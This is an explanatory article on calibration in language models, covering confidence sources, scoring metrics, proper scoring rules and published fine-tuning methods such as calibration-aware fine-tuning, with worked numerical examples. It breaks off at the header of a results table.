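# Training language models to state calibrated confidence: the published fine-tuning methods and the papers that introduced them

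## What calibrated confidence is and how training can change it

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It produces an answer to almost any question, right or wrong, in much the same tone. A confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that goes with an answer and expresses how likely the answer is to be correct. The model is calibrated when these numbers match the outcomes: of a hundred answers with a confidence of 0.8, about eighty are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition for perfect calibration as

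$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence, however, doesn't show which answers are wrong. A person or program deciding whether to act on an answer, check it or drop it can use a calibrated confidence to estimate how often acting on such answers will go wrong. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though OpenAI's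 earlier report on GPT-4 had included some.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can improve calibration. What it has to change depends on where the confidence comes from.

### Where a confidence can come from

Answer probability needs no extra machinery, because the model computes it anyway. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ it is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

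Longer answers have smaller products of token probabilities, so many researchers take the $T$-th root, which gives the geometric mean. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split the probability between them. Multiple-choice questions with lettered options avoid this split. The probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average answer probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had produced the answers.

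A separate predictor is a small additional output layer that only estimates correctness. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained one at the AI company Anthropic to output P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly (IK stands for "I know"). They also tested P(True), the probability the model assigns to the token "True" after reading a proposed answer. The two have different targets. If a model gets a question right in 7 of 10 samples, the ideal P(IK) is 0.7, while the ideal P(True) is 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

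A stated confidence is text, such as "Confidence: 70%". It is visible to anyone who can read the output, and it tends to be a round number: in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, according to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated values often fall on multiples of 5%, whereas fewer than 1% of token probabilities do. There is also a way to read a finer number off the same text. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the probabilities $P(d)$ of the ten digits that could follow "0." and computes the average

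$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right),$$

so that a model which splits its probability evenly between the digits 6 and 7 has a confidence of 0.70.

People mostly express uncertainty to each other in words ("probably", "I am fairly sure"), which are hard to score. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Every metric below needs a number, so a researcher who trains a model to hedge in words must first choose how to map phrases to probabilities.

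### Four metrics on ten answers

All the usual metrics use two values for each answer, the confidence $c_i$ and a correctness label $y_i$, which is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The ten answers here are invented.

| Answer | Confidence | Label | Squared error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 | −2.30 |
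| 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | −0.29 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4900 | −1.20 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 | −0.43 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.1225 | −0.43 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.4900 | −1.20 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | −0.29 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

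$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

With five bins of equal width, answers 1 to 4 fall in the top bin. Their mean confidence is 0.925 and their accuracy is 0.75, a gap of 0.175. Answers 5 to 7 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.667, and answers 8 to 10 have a mean confidence of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.333, so both gaps are 0.033. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.175 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.09. With ten bins, it would be 0.23.

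The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

For the table it is 0.2175. Some statisticians sum the squares over both outcomes, right and wrong, which doubles every value, so a comparison between papers has to start with the formula. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the confidence gave to what happened, and higher is better:

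$$\text{LS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

The log score here is −0.64, and answer 3 accounts for more than a third of that. A confidence of exactly 1 in a wrong answer would make the score minus infinity. The log score with its sign reversed is the cross-entropy loss, also called negative log likelihood, which most neural networks are trained to minimize.

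AUROC looks only at order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of them and one is a tie. Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 17.5/24, or 0.73. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving every confidence in the table would not change the AUROC but would make the calibration much worse.

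### Proper scoring rules and the p = 0.7 question

A metric used as a training objective has to meet a stricter requirement, because training will exploit whatever the metric rewards. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. Let $S(P,Q)$ be the expected reward of a forecaster who reports the probabilities $P$ when the true ones are $Q$. A scoring rule is proper if $S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q)$ for all $P$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P = Q$. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster maximizes expected reward only by reporting the true probabilities.

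Take a question that a model answers correctly in 7 of 10 samples, so that $p = 0.7$, and suppose that nothing available to the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If it reports a confidence $c$ each time, the expected Brier loss is

$$0.7\,(1-c)^2 + 0.3\,c^2 = (c - 0.7)^2 + 0.21.$$

The loss is 0.21 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.25 at 0.9. No choice of $c$ can bring it below 0.21, which is $p(1-p)$. That minimum falls only if the model answers the question more consistently or detects some sign of which answers are wrong.

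| Confidence reported | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Expected log score (higher is better) | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.76 | −∞ |
| Expected linear score (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The linear score in the last row is the probability placed on what happened, which is $c$ for a right answer and $1-c$ for a wrong one. Gneiting and Raftery use it as an example of an improper rule. A model trained on it would learn to report 1.0 on this question. ECE also can't replace a proper rule, because a model that gave 0.6 for all ten answers in the earlier table would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.24.

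Papers use different sign conventions for scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, while most recent statistical work treats them as losses to minimise, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, so the Brier score appears there with a minus sign or as one minus the squared error.

### Three routes from the goal to the weights

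Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each improving some objective. That objective can include calibration as a differentiable loss, a reward on sampled outputs, or a preference between pairs of outputs.

When the confidence is a smooth function of the weights, training can use the Brier or log score directly as a differentiable loss. Answer probabilities, a predictor's output and the digit average all meet this condition. For the question with p = 0.7, if the confidence is 0.9, the slope of the expected Brier loss with respect to the confidence is 2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4. Each gradient step lowers the confidence until it reaches 0.7, where the slope is zero.

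The gradient of a scoring rule can't pass through a stated number, because picking the token "9" over "7" is a discrete step with no slope. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) avoids this problem by training on examples of the text the model should have produced, such as an answer followed by "Confidence: 70%". Training raises the log probability of those tokens. The loss no longer includes the scoring rule, so calibration depends on the examples. The loss also doesn't account for the distance between numbers. If the target is 70%, a model that puts its remaining probability on 69% does no better than one that puts it on 10%.

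Many of these experiments use LoRA to save memory. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, so the model computes with $W + BA$. It works with any of the three routes.

Reinforcement learning lets the model write its answer and its confidence, scores the finished text, and makes the text more or less likely according to the score. The policy gradient that does this is

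$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(r(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ is the model, $r(y)$ the reward for output $y$ and $b$ a baseline. Outputs that beat the baseline become more likely. The reward needs no slope, so a Brier score on a stated number is admissible. When an automatic check of the answer sets the reward, the usual name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The two common algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, while GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward and usually divides by its standard deviation. Both limit how far one update can move the model.

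A proper reward favors the calibrated confidence on average, but the signal is noisy, so it takes many samples to detect. On the p = 0.7 question, with the negative squared error as reward, an output that states 0.9 receives −0.01 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, while one that states 0.7 receives −0.09 or −0.49. The overconfident output therefore receives the higher reward in seven cases out of ten. Stating 0.7 has the higher average reward, but only by 0.04, and the reward for stating 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.37.

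Preference pairs remove the reward from training and keep only a ranking. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a better output $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ for the same question and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ a constant that sets how closely the trained model stays to the copy. The calibration goal lives entirely in the choice of pairs, and a sensible-looking choice can fail. Suppose each pair holds one sampled answer with two confidences, 0.9 and 0.7, and the better Brier score wins. On the p = 0.7 question 0.9 wins 70% of the pairs, and training moves the model towards it. A pair records which output scored better and loses by how much,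 and the Brier score is proper only because of the amounts. If the winner is instead the number closer to the measured share of right answers, 0.7 wins every time.

### Rescaling afterwards, and asking differently

Two cheaper options leave the weights alone, and any training method has to justify itself against them. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibration, divides the logits $z$ (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities) by one number $T$:

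$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \text{softmax}(z/T)_k.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. Developers choose the $T$ that minimises negative log likelihood on held-out data with known answers. Changing $T$ doesn't change which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues found that this method reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for an image classifier on CIFAR-100, and from 8.02% to 4.11% for a text classifier on 20 News. Language models trained on human preferences often give their answers probabilities that are too high. Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting these models' temperature restored fairly good calibration on several evaluations.

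Temperature scaling is limited because it has only one parameter, which applies to every question. For a yes-or-no confidence, a temperature of 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.70, 0.99 into 0.85, and 0.6 into 0.54. Rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same, and a model whose confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones gets no help. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the held-out data resemble the data the model will meet later. More flexible corrections include Platt scaling (a logistic regression on the score) and isotonic regression (a rising step function). *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) evaluates both on mathematics questions, where the probabilities of the answer tokens are especially overconfident. The same corrections can also be applied to a stated confidence, but the user still sees the original number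 in the model's answer.

Prompting means finding a better way to ask the model for its confidence. Simply asking works badly with small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to stated confidence by comparing it with answer probability in five larger models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between outputs set the reward. The tests used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (school science) and 817 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), with answer probability estimated from ten samples per question. For the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.140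 for answer probability and 0.068 for the stated number. On SciQ, asking for a single number lowered ECE only from 0.256 to 0.234, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered it to 0.065. Claude 1 did worse with a single stated number on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216), and the results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. All the questions had short factual answers, and the paper leaves open whether the results extend to reasoning tasks.

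Their finding is now best read as applying only to the models they tested and the way they measured confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that stated confidence and answer probability have similar ECE in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, with stated confidence often slightly better. Kim and Kang used the prompt from Tian and colleagues on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, and found that stated confidence had a higher average ECE, 0.433 against about 0.31 for answer probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the form with the lower ECE changed when they read the answer probability in a different context. These models are much smaller than GPT-4, so the result does not overturn the one from 2023, but it does mean that neither form can be assumed to be better for a new model.

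### The choices, in order

Anyone training a model for calibration has to choose the form of confidence first, because that choice determines which training objectives are available. A program with access to token probabilities can use the answer probability or a separate predictor, but a reader who sees only text needs a stated number or a hedge.

Correctness labels can come from several sources. Exact match is strict and marks valid paraphrases as wrong. Unit tests and verified final answers suit code and mathematics, while free text often needs another model as judge. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge for two of their datasets but switched to GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human evaluator. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, observe that papers often leave the correctness criterion implicit and then compare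 results based on different criteria. The labels must also describe the answers of the model being trained, and they become outdated as those answers change. If the training target is the share of sampled answers that are correct, its precision depends on the number of samples. A share of 0.7 from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.14.

The third choice is the objective, which consists of a scoring rule and a training method that keeps the rule proper. The test is run last, but it is safest to fix it before training starts by writing down the bins, the correctness criterion and at least one dataset from outside the training domain. The test should report the Brier score and AUROC as well as ECE. It should also include the original model with a fitted temperature as a baseline, since fitting a temperature takes almost no compute and the result may already be good enough.

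## Adjusting the probabilities of the answer itself

In a multiple-choice or classification task the model picks from a fixed list, so its whole answer can be one token, such as "B" or "Unsafe". The confidence is the probability of that token, usually rescaled so that the permitted options add up to 1:

$$\hat p_j(x) = \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\sum_k \pi(k \mid x)}.$$

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found that the rescaling raised AUROC from 0.457 to 0.788 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It made almost no difference for GLM-4-9B.

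A training loss can adjust this confidence directly. The methods below need questions with known answers and access to the model's token probabilities. Most are based on work on image classifiers.

### Losses inherited from classifiers

The ordinary loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, $-\log \hat p_y$, where $y$ is the correct option. Suppose a model meets many two-option questions that look alike to it, and option A is correct in 70% of them. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so it is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. But a large network that sees the same questions many times can memorize which of them have A as the answer, and the training loss keeps falling as its confidence in each answer approaches 1. The model is then overconfident on new questions.

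Label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2016), softens the target. The correct option gets $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, and the other $K-1$ options share the rest:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log \hat p_y - \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq y}\log \hat p_k.$$

Raising confidence above $1-\varepsilon$ now increases the loss, even for a network that has memorized its training set. But the loss is no longer proper. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the confidence that minimizes it on the 70% questions is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

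Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct option:

$$-(1-\hat p_y)^{\gamma}\log \hat p_y.$$

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti et al., 2020) proposed using focal loss, which came from object detection, for calibration. Examples that the network already gets right with high confidence add almost nothing to this loss, so training does little to push their confidence closer to 1. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. With $\gamma = 2$, the loss on questions the model gets right 70% of the time is lowest at a confidence of about 0.58. Focal loss lowers confidence by a fixed rule, regardless of how often the model is right, which helps an overconfident model but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

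ECE itself is hard to minimize directly because, with ordinary bins, it gives no useful gradient. In the ten-answer example above, answers 1 to 4 share the top bin and are overconfident on average. The gradient pushes all four confidences down at the same rate, whether the answer is right or wrong, because they enter the formula only through the bin's mean. Accuracy and bin membership change in jumps, which the gradient doesn't reflect. Lowering answer 4 from 0.90 to 0.80 reduces the ECE from 0.09 to 0.08, but one more small step moves the answer into the next bin and raises the ECE to 0.10.

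Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, got rid of the bins by comparing answers in pairs. In the notation used here, their maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) is

$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(y_i - c_i)(y_j - c_j)\,k(c_i, c_j).$$

The kernel $k$ is close to 1 when two confidences are similar and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If a model gives 0.9 to many answers and only 75% of them are right, the differences $y_i - c_i$ average −0.15. The sum of their products is then positive, and training can reduce it by lowering those confidences. Kumar and colleagues add this term to cross-entropy and prove that the term reaches its minimum at perfect calibration. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* later generalized kernel measures of this kind to cover regression as well as classification.

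Soft-binned ECE keeps the bins but blurs their edges. Karandikar and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (2021), let each answer belong partly to every bin, with a weight that depends on its distance from the bin's center $\xi_m$:

$$u_m(c) = \frac{\exp\left(-(c-\xi_m)^2/T\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(-(c-\xi_l)^2/T\right)}.$$

The accuracy and mean confidence of a bin become weighted averages, so soft-binned ECE changes smoothly as a confidence moves from one bin toward another. A small $T$ makes the bin edges nearly hard again. A single constant confidence can minimize MMCE and soft-binned ECE, just as it can ordinary ECE, so both are used alongside cross-entropy rather than in place of it.

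Desai and Durrett were among the first to apply such ideas to language models, testing label smoothing and temperature scaling on BERT and RoBERTa in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020). Kong and colleagues (2020) added regularizing terms to the fine-tuning of BERT, and Jiang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned text generators such as T5 to calibrate the probabilities of candidate answers. None of these models had gone through preference training, which has since become the main suspected cause when a chat model's answer probabilities are too high.

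### What preference training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) first drew attention to the problem. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and training on human feedback made its calibration clearly worse. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found ECEs between 14.22% and 20.10% in four open chat models and blamed an effect called preference collapse. After training on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, a model favors the preferred answer more strongly than people do:

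$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)+\pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

The effect can be large under the usual training objective, which maximizes a learned reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one of two answers. In the standard model of preferences, the rewards of the two answers then differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and the optimum multiplies the starting model's odds by exp(0.85/$\beta$). If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability, the preferred answer's probability rises to 70% at $\beta = 1$, which matches the annotators. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 4,800 and the probability rises to 99.98%.

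Xiao and colleagues argue that this habit carries over to exam questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one of the options A to D whether or not that option is correct. Their calibration plots are consistent with this explanation, but they did not vary the amount of collapse and measure the effect on ECE. Vicuna-7B, one of their four models, is also weak evidence for it. They count it as trained with human feedback, but they describe it in their appendix as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 shared conversations, which is SFT.

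Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward also produces overconfidence, and does so more directly. On the 70% questions, the expected reward of a model that picks A with probability $c$ is the improper linear score described earlier, which is highest at $c = 1$. Xie and colleagues argue more generally that cross-entropy training fits the frequencies in the data, while a policy gradient keeps moving probability toward whatever gets a slightly higher reward. Reward models that favor confident wording are a separate cause, which affects what the model writes rather than the probability of a letter.

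Overconfidence after such training is common but not universal. Xiao and colleagues left out Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was already decent. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, GLM-4-9B had an ECE of 0.037 on BoolQ and 0.016 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, while Qwen3-4B had 0.149 and 0.182. Developers should therefore measure a model's calibration before trying to correct it.

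### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues start from the finished chat model, since developers often have no access to earlier versions. The prompt asks for a single letter, and the confidence is the rescaled probability of that letter. They use two SFT losses. The simpler one is cross-entropy on the correct letter $y$ alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}_1} = -\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The other also trains the model to predict the text of the question and its options, token by token, in order to teach more of the subject matter:

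$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}_2} = -\Bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\log \pi(x^t \mid x^{t-1},\dots,x^1)\Bigr].$$

They can add an ECE penalty with weight $\lambda$ to either loss. Training avoids the problem of hard bins by alternating between two tasks, as in an expectation-maximization algorithm. Each round goes as follows.

1. Run the current model on all training questions and sort them into $M$ bins of equal width by the confidence of the top option.
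2. Compute the accuracy $q_m$ of each bin.
3. Build a target for each question in the bin. The top option gets $q_m$, and the other options share $1 - q_m$ in a way that preserves their order.
4. Update the weights to minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECE}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECE}}$ is the mean squared error between the model's option probabilities and the targets.

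If the model's accuracy on questions with confidence above 0.9 is 0.72, the top option for each of those questions gets a target of 0.72. The bins and accuracies stay fixed during the update, so the penalty has a smooth gradient. Right and wrong answers in the same bin have the same target, so the SFT loss has to separate them, not the penalty.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) uses $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}_1}$ without the penalty. Xiao and colleagues found that adding the penalty gave similar results and reported the version without it. Regularized CFT (RCFT) combines $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}_2}$ with the penalty at $\lambda = 1$. For both methods, they trained for five epochs on two GPUs, using a memory-saving form of LoRA. The training set had 3,000 questions from MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), and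 the test set had 2,000 others from the same sources. The table gives ECE, computed with ten bins, and accuracy, both in percent.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, fitted temperature | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.53 | 11.26 | 2.39 | 8.97 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 83.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.22 | 5.98 | 3.79 | 4.74 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 60.2 |
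| OLMo 2-7B | 15.55 | 6.65 | 5.44 | 9.89 | 62.1 | 66.1 | 85.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.10 | 8.02 | 6.51 | 9.79 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 83.0 |

The main result, a fall in ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, thus comes from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answer letters. The CFT models kept most of their chat quality, scoring at most 0.6 points below their originals on Arena-Hard, where a stronger model judges responses. Label smoothing on the same data did much worse, with an ECE of 18.98% for the Llama model. The paper does not explain this result, which is puzzling because smoothed labels train a model towards lower confidence than plain ones do.

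CFT's lead over temperature scaling is less secure than it appears in the table. On 2,000 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions outside the training data, temperature scaling had the lower ECE for Llama (6.79% against 6.88%) and Vicuna (2.24% against 3.31%), while CFT had a clearly lower ECE for the other two models. Xiao and colleagues also measured class-wise ECE, which covers the probability of every option, not just the chosen one. On the in-domain questions, temperature scaling had a better class-wise ECE than CFT for all four models.

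The reported ECE also differed with the number of bins. With 14 bins, OLMo 2's out-of-domain ECE was 2.72% after temperature scaling and 5.73% after CFT. With ten bins, it was 11.60% and 2.25%, so the ranking reversed. A change that large is hard to attribute to the bins alone, and the two sets of results may come from different runs. The paper reports neither Brier scores nor AUROC, which would have been less sensitive to the number of bins.

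### The calibratable and non-calibratable regimes

RCFT has higher accuracy and higher ECE than CFT for every model in the table. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theory of two regimes. They define a target model $\pi^*$ as the most accurate model whose ECE is zero. Models less accurate than $\pi^*$ are in the calibratable regime, where perfect calibration is possible without losing accuracy. More accurate models are in the non-calibratable regime, where perfect calibration is impossible and some trade-off between accuracy and calibration is unavoidable.

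The impossibility follows from the definition. If $\pi^*$ is the most accurate model with zero ECE, then any more accurate model must have an ECE above zero. The theory has content only if such models exist, and a simple example gives reason to doubt that they do. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly, its choices can be left unchanged while the confidence in each is set to 0.85 and the remaining 0.15 is divided among the other options. Accuracy is still 85%, and the ECE is now zero. The paper's bounds assume a model that can represent any distribution over responses, which would make this adjustment possible. Under that assumption, every achievable accuracy is compatible with zero ECE, and the non-calibratable regime is empty.

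It may still be hard to improve accuracy and calibration together with a particular training procedure. The paper's experiments on $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty, give some evidence on this. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}_2}$ and no penalty, the four models reached accuracies of 83% to 91% and ECEs of 8.8% to 12.2%. At $\lambda = 1$, three of them lost 3 to 8 points of accuracy with almost no change in ECE. Vicuna's ECE improved from 12.19% to 4.74%, but its accuracy dropped from 83% to 60%. At $\lambda = 1.8$, the models' accuracies fell to between 39% and 49%. With the penalty alone, the models guessed at random, with accuracies near 25% and ECEs between 0.02% and 1.3%.

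Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature only to the original models. Fitting one to the RCFT models as well would help to settle the matter. It would not change their accuracy, so if it lowered their ECE, it would show that the supposed barrier does not exist. The accuracy gains also need checking. For Llama, RCFT raised in-domain accuracy by 21 points after training on only 3,000 questions, but it raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by less than 2. Newly learned subject knowledge could explain that pattern, but so could overlap between the training and test questions.

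Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say where the threshold lies for a given architecture. Researchers therefore have to train a model and measure its ECE to tell which regime it is in, so they can't use the theory to choose a method in advance.

### A loss on every generated token

Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, extended the idea from single letters to free-form answers. Their loss compares the model's most probable token at each position with the token in the reference answer and sorts the positions into a correct set $C$ and a wrong set $W$. With $p_i$ for the probability of the top token and $H_i$ for the entropy of the whole distribution (how widely it is spread), the loss is

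$$-\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} p_i \log \tanh H_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}(1-p_i)\log(1-\tanh H_i).$$

Tanh maps the entropy to the range from 0 to 1. The loss reaches zero when every correct token has a probability of 1 and every wrong token has a spread-out distribution. This would separate right from wrong perfectly, which is more than calibration requires and usually not achievable.

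When the model can't separate correct tokens from incorrect ones, the formula doesn't train it to match its confidence to its accuracy. Each sum is divided by the size of its own set, so the share of correct tokens doesn't affect the loss. If the model can't distinguish the tokens in a batch and gives them all the same distribution, the loss is the same whether 50% or 90% of them are correct, and so is the confidence that minimizes it. As printed, the formula also contains nothing that raises the probability of the reference token when the model's first choice is wrong.

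The measured results are better than expected from this analysis. Krishnan and colleagues trained Llama-2 models with LoRA for three epochs on 20% of the development or validation questions in CoQA (conversations about a passage) and TriviaQA, and tested on the rest. The ECE figures compare ordinary fine-tuning with the new loss.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | New loss |
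|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.056 | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| Llama-2-13B, CoQA | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.137 |

Accuracy on CoQA was the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, at about 93% for the smaller model. Separation improved, with that model's AUROC on CoQA rising from 0.625 to 0.696 when average token entropy was the signal. When the model was trained on CoQA and tested on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.827, against 0.720 for ordinary fine-tuning. ECE on TriviaQA is still large, so the loss looks more useful for ranking answers by risk than for producing a number that a user can take at face value.

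### When the model reasons before it answers

Models now often write out their reasoning before they choose an option, which changes what the probability of the final token measures. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 responses to each question from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, the token that states the decision had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right.

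They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The decision followed the substituted reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability was still close to 1. The final token only copies the conclusion the reasoning has already reached, so its probability reflects how clearly the text points to an option and depends little on whether that option is correct.

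Reinforcement learning can't fix this by choosing among samples, since there are hardly any samples with moderate confidence to reinforce. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore treat the decision token separately. Their method applies GRPO to the reasoning as usual, sets the advantage of the decision token to zero, and adds a cross-entropy loss for that token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y_d), \qquad \lambda = 0.001.$$

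The target assigns a probability of 1 to the model's decision if it is right, and is uniform over the $K$ options if it is wrong. The uniform target lowers the confidence without training the model to write an option that it has just rejected in its reasoning.

That choice builds in a bias toward overconfidence, so the loss reduces overconfidence but does not eliminate it. When a decision is right with probability $p$ and the text gives no further sign of whether it is right, the best confidence under these targets is the average target, $p + (1-p)/K$. For $p = 0.7$, that is 0.76 with five options and 0.85 with two.

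They trained on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA and, separately, on 500 prompts from OpenAI's content-moderation dataset. For out-of-domain tests, they used OpenBookQA and XSTest, a set of prompts that sound unsafe but often aren't. Each cell shows the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy and then its ECE, in percent. The SFT model answers without reasoning first.

| Dataset | Original | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with the added loss |
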